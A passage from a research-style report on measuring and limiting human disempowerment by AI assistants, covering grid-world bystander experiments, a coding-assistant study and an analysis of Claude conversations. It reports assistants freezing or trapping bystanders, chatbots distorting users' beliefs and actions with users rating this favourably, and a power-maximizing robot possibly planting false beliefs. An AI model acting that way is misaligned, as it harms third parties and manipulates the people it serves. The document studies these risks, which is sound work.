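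For breakdowns, they recommend an assumed rate $\delta$ above $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the robot's discount factor. The reason is probably that a rarer failure hardly affects a discounted total. If the breakdown is permanent, the share of discounted time that comes after it is

$$\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a 1% daily chance of breakdown, this share is about half, so the electronic locks would have an expected average shortfall of about 1 bit, far above the 0.2-bit limit used earlier. With a 0.1% daily chance, the share is only 9% and the expected average shortfall is 0.18 bits, so the assistant could install the locks.

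Under the harsher assumption, no plan in the three-plan house can guarantee zero shortfall, as a strict floor requires, because a corrupted assistant could choose Blocked every day. The assistant can still minimize the expected total shortfall, which gives it a reason to limit the damage it could do later, for example by giving the person a spare key.

A designer could also set a separate floor on what the person could do if the assistant stopped today, equal to what they could do before it arrived. For someone who has never been able to open the doors alone, that level is 0 bits, so the floor is attainable. If the person could already reach every room, the floor would rule out the electronic locks. To check the floor, someone would have to switch the assistant off occasionally, with help nearby, and see what the person can still do. The test might also reveal skills the person has lost through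 lack of practice.

### People the floor doesn't measure

The main evidence about bystanders comes from Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated environments introduced in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Each is a 5-by-5 grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and trained assistants with two objectives. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with lower effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

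| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another never freed a bystander who started trapped in a corner, because doing so wouldn't have helped the user.

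The 96% figure comes from an assistant that repeatedly froze the bystander near the user. According to the paper, it did this because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's inferred goal. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

These percentages show that the problem is not limited to a few contrived layouts, but they don't predict how often it would happen in homes, because the generator deliberately started the user where boxes could trap them. They also don't show how many bits bystanders lost. Because the estimate assumes that everyone, including the assistant, moves randomly over the next three steps, it can miss deliberate blocking, just as a frozen measure can.

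The researchers also trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, using 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The summed objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

The sum of two people's empowerment can rise while one of them loses options, as with the aggregate discussed earlier. A separate floor for each person would keep both above the minimum, though in a cramped space it may be impossible to meet both floors. Nobody has tested separate floors in Disempower-Grid.

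Either approach protects only the people whose options the system measures. The paper notes that the summed objective may require unrealistic knowledge of what each bystander can do, and a floor would require the same. In simulation, Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025, *In Search of a Lost Metric*) computed the empowerment of pedestrians near a moving robot and found that it differed significantly between navigation policies. But they counted only the pedestrians' movement and assumed that the robot's sensors gave the position of everyone nearby. If the assistant's delivery blocked a neighbor's driveway, the calculation would not include that neighbor.

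### Assistants that work through language

#### Leaving decisions to the programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* comes closest to applying empowerment to a language assistant in real use. The researchers trained a coding assistant on finished programs. They cut each program at a random point and used a language model to compute the probability of the text that followed. They kept the longest stretch with a probability above $2^{-\eta}$, for a chosen threshold $\eta$, and trained the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

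The justification is a bound on effective empowerment. If $a$ is the next piece of text the person writes and $s^+$ is the later state of the program, then

$$I(a;s^+\mid s)\le H(a\mid s).$$

Text that is easy to predict has low entropy, so the person has little influence through writing it and gives up little by letting the assistant write it. But entropy is an upper bound on empowerment, so it can't show that the person keeps any minimum. The researchers also estimate the entropy from a single sample, using a language model instead of the actual person. In the user study $\eta$ was 4, so the training text could include stretches that the model gave a probability of only about 6%.

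The threshold affects only the choice of training text, and it is not computed while the programmer works. At that point, the programmer's main protection is being able to reject a suggestion.

Each of the 18 participants worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. The comparison assistant was the same underlying model without the special training, with its suggestions limited to 20 tokens.

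| Result | Empowerment-trained | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for practical use | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average suggestion length, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People preferred the empowerment-trained assistant, but it is unclear how much of that preference was due to control. The assistant interrupted them less often and made shorter suggestions, which many programmers might prefer regardless of how much control they had. The study didn't measure anyone's options in bits. It also covered only competitive programming problems, and the researchers mention writing assistance only as a possible future use.

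#### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied a much larger sample, 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A language model first filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated each remaining conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, on a scale from none to severe. Software also grouped summaries of the conversations so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

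Severe potential was rare. The most common form, the potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The classifier also found signs of actual distortion. In 0.048% of conversations a user adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% a user took a distorted action, such as sending a message the chatbot had written and regretting it. The researchers think both figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret something may never tell the chatbot.

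Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale the model could still confuse moderate with severe. A rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are affected. If the severe cases were spread evenly, someone with 1,000 conversations would have a 53% chance of having at least one, but they are probably concentrated among fewer people.

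A designer can't use any of these rates to set a floor, because the study measures what happens to people's beliefs, values and actions rather than what people are able to do. Someone who lets a chatbot write a public comment that misstates their views counts as disempowered, even though they could have written their own. Sharma and colleagues also don't count losing the ability to navigate by the stars as disempowering for someone who has GPS. A prisoner with very few options can still be empowered in their sense by seeing the situation accurately and acting on their own values.

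A floor on options would therefore miss much of the harm they describe. If a chatbot convinces someone that their colleagues are spying on them, that person can still send any message they could send before, so their empowerment may not change. Maximizing human power doesn't rule this out either. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might sometimes give people false beliefs about each other if that helped those people reach more goals. A designer who wanted to prevent distorted beliefs would need a separate constraint.

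User approval is a poor way to check for such harm. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the people who gave ratings had changed. An assistant that met a limit at release might no longer meet it a year later.

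*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) comes closer to measuring control. It rates 250,000 conversations on a five-level scale, from the AI acting alone to the human having complete control. People led most of the collaborations, but nearly every type of task included conversations at all levels. This suggests that people choose how much to delegate each time, so a fixed minimum for each task would stop some of them from handing over work they don't want to do. The levels also can't replace a measure of empowerment in bits, since a person could have complete control over a choice between two useless drafts.
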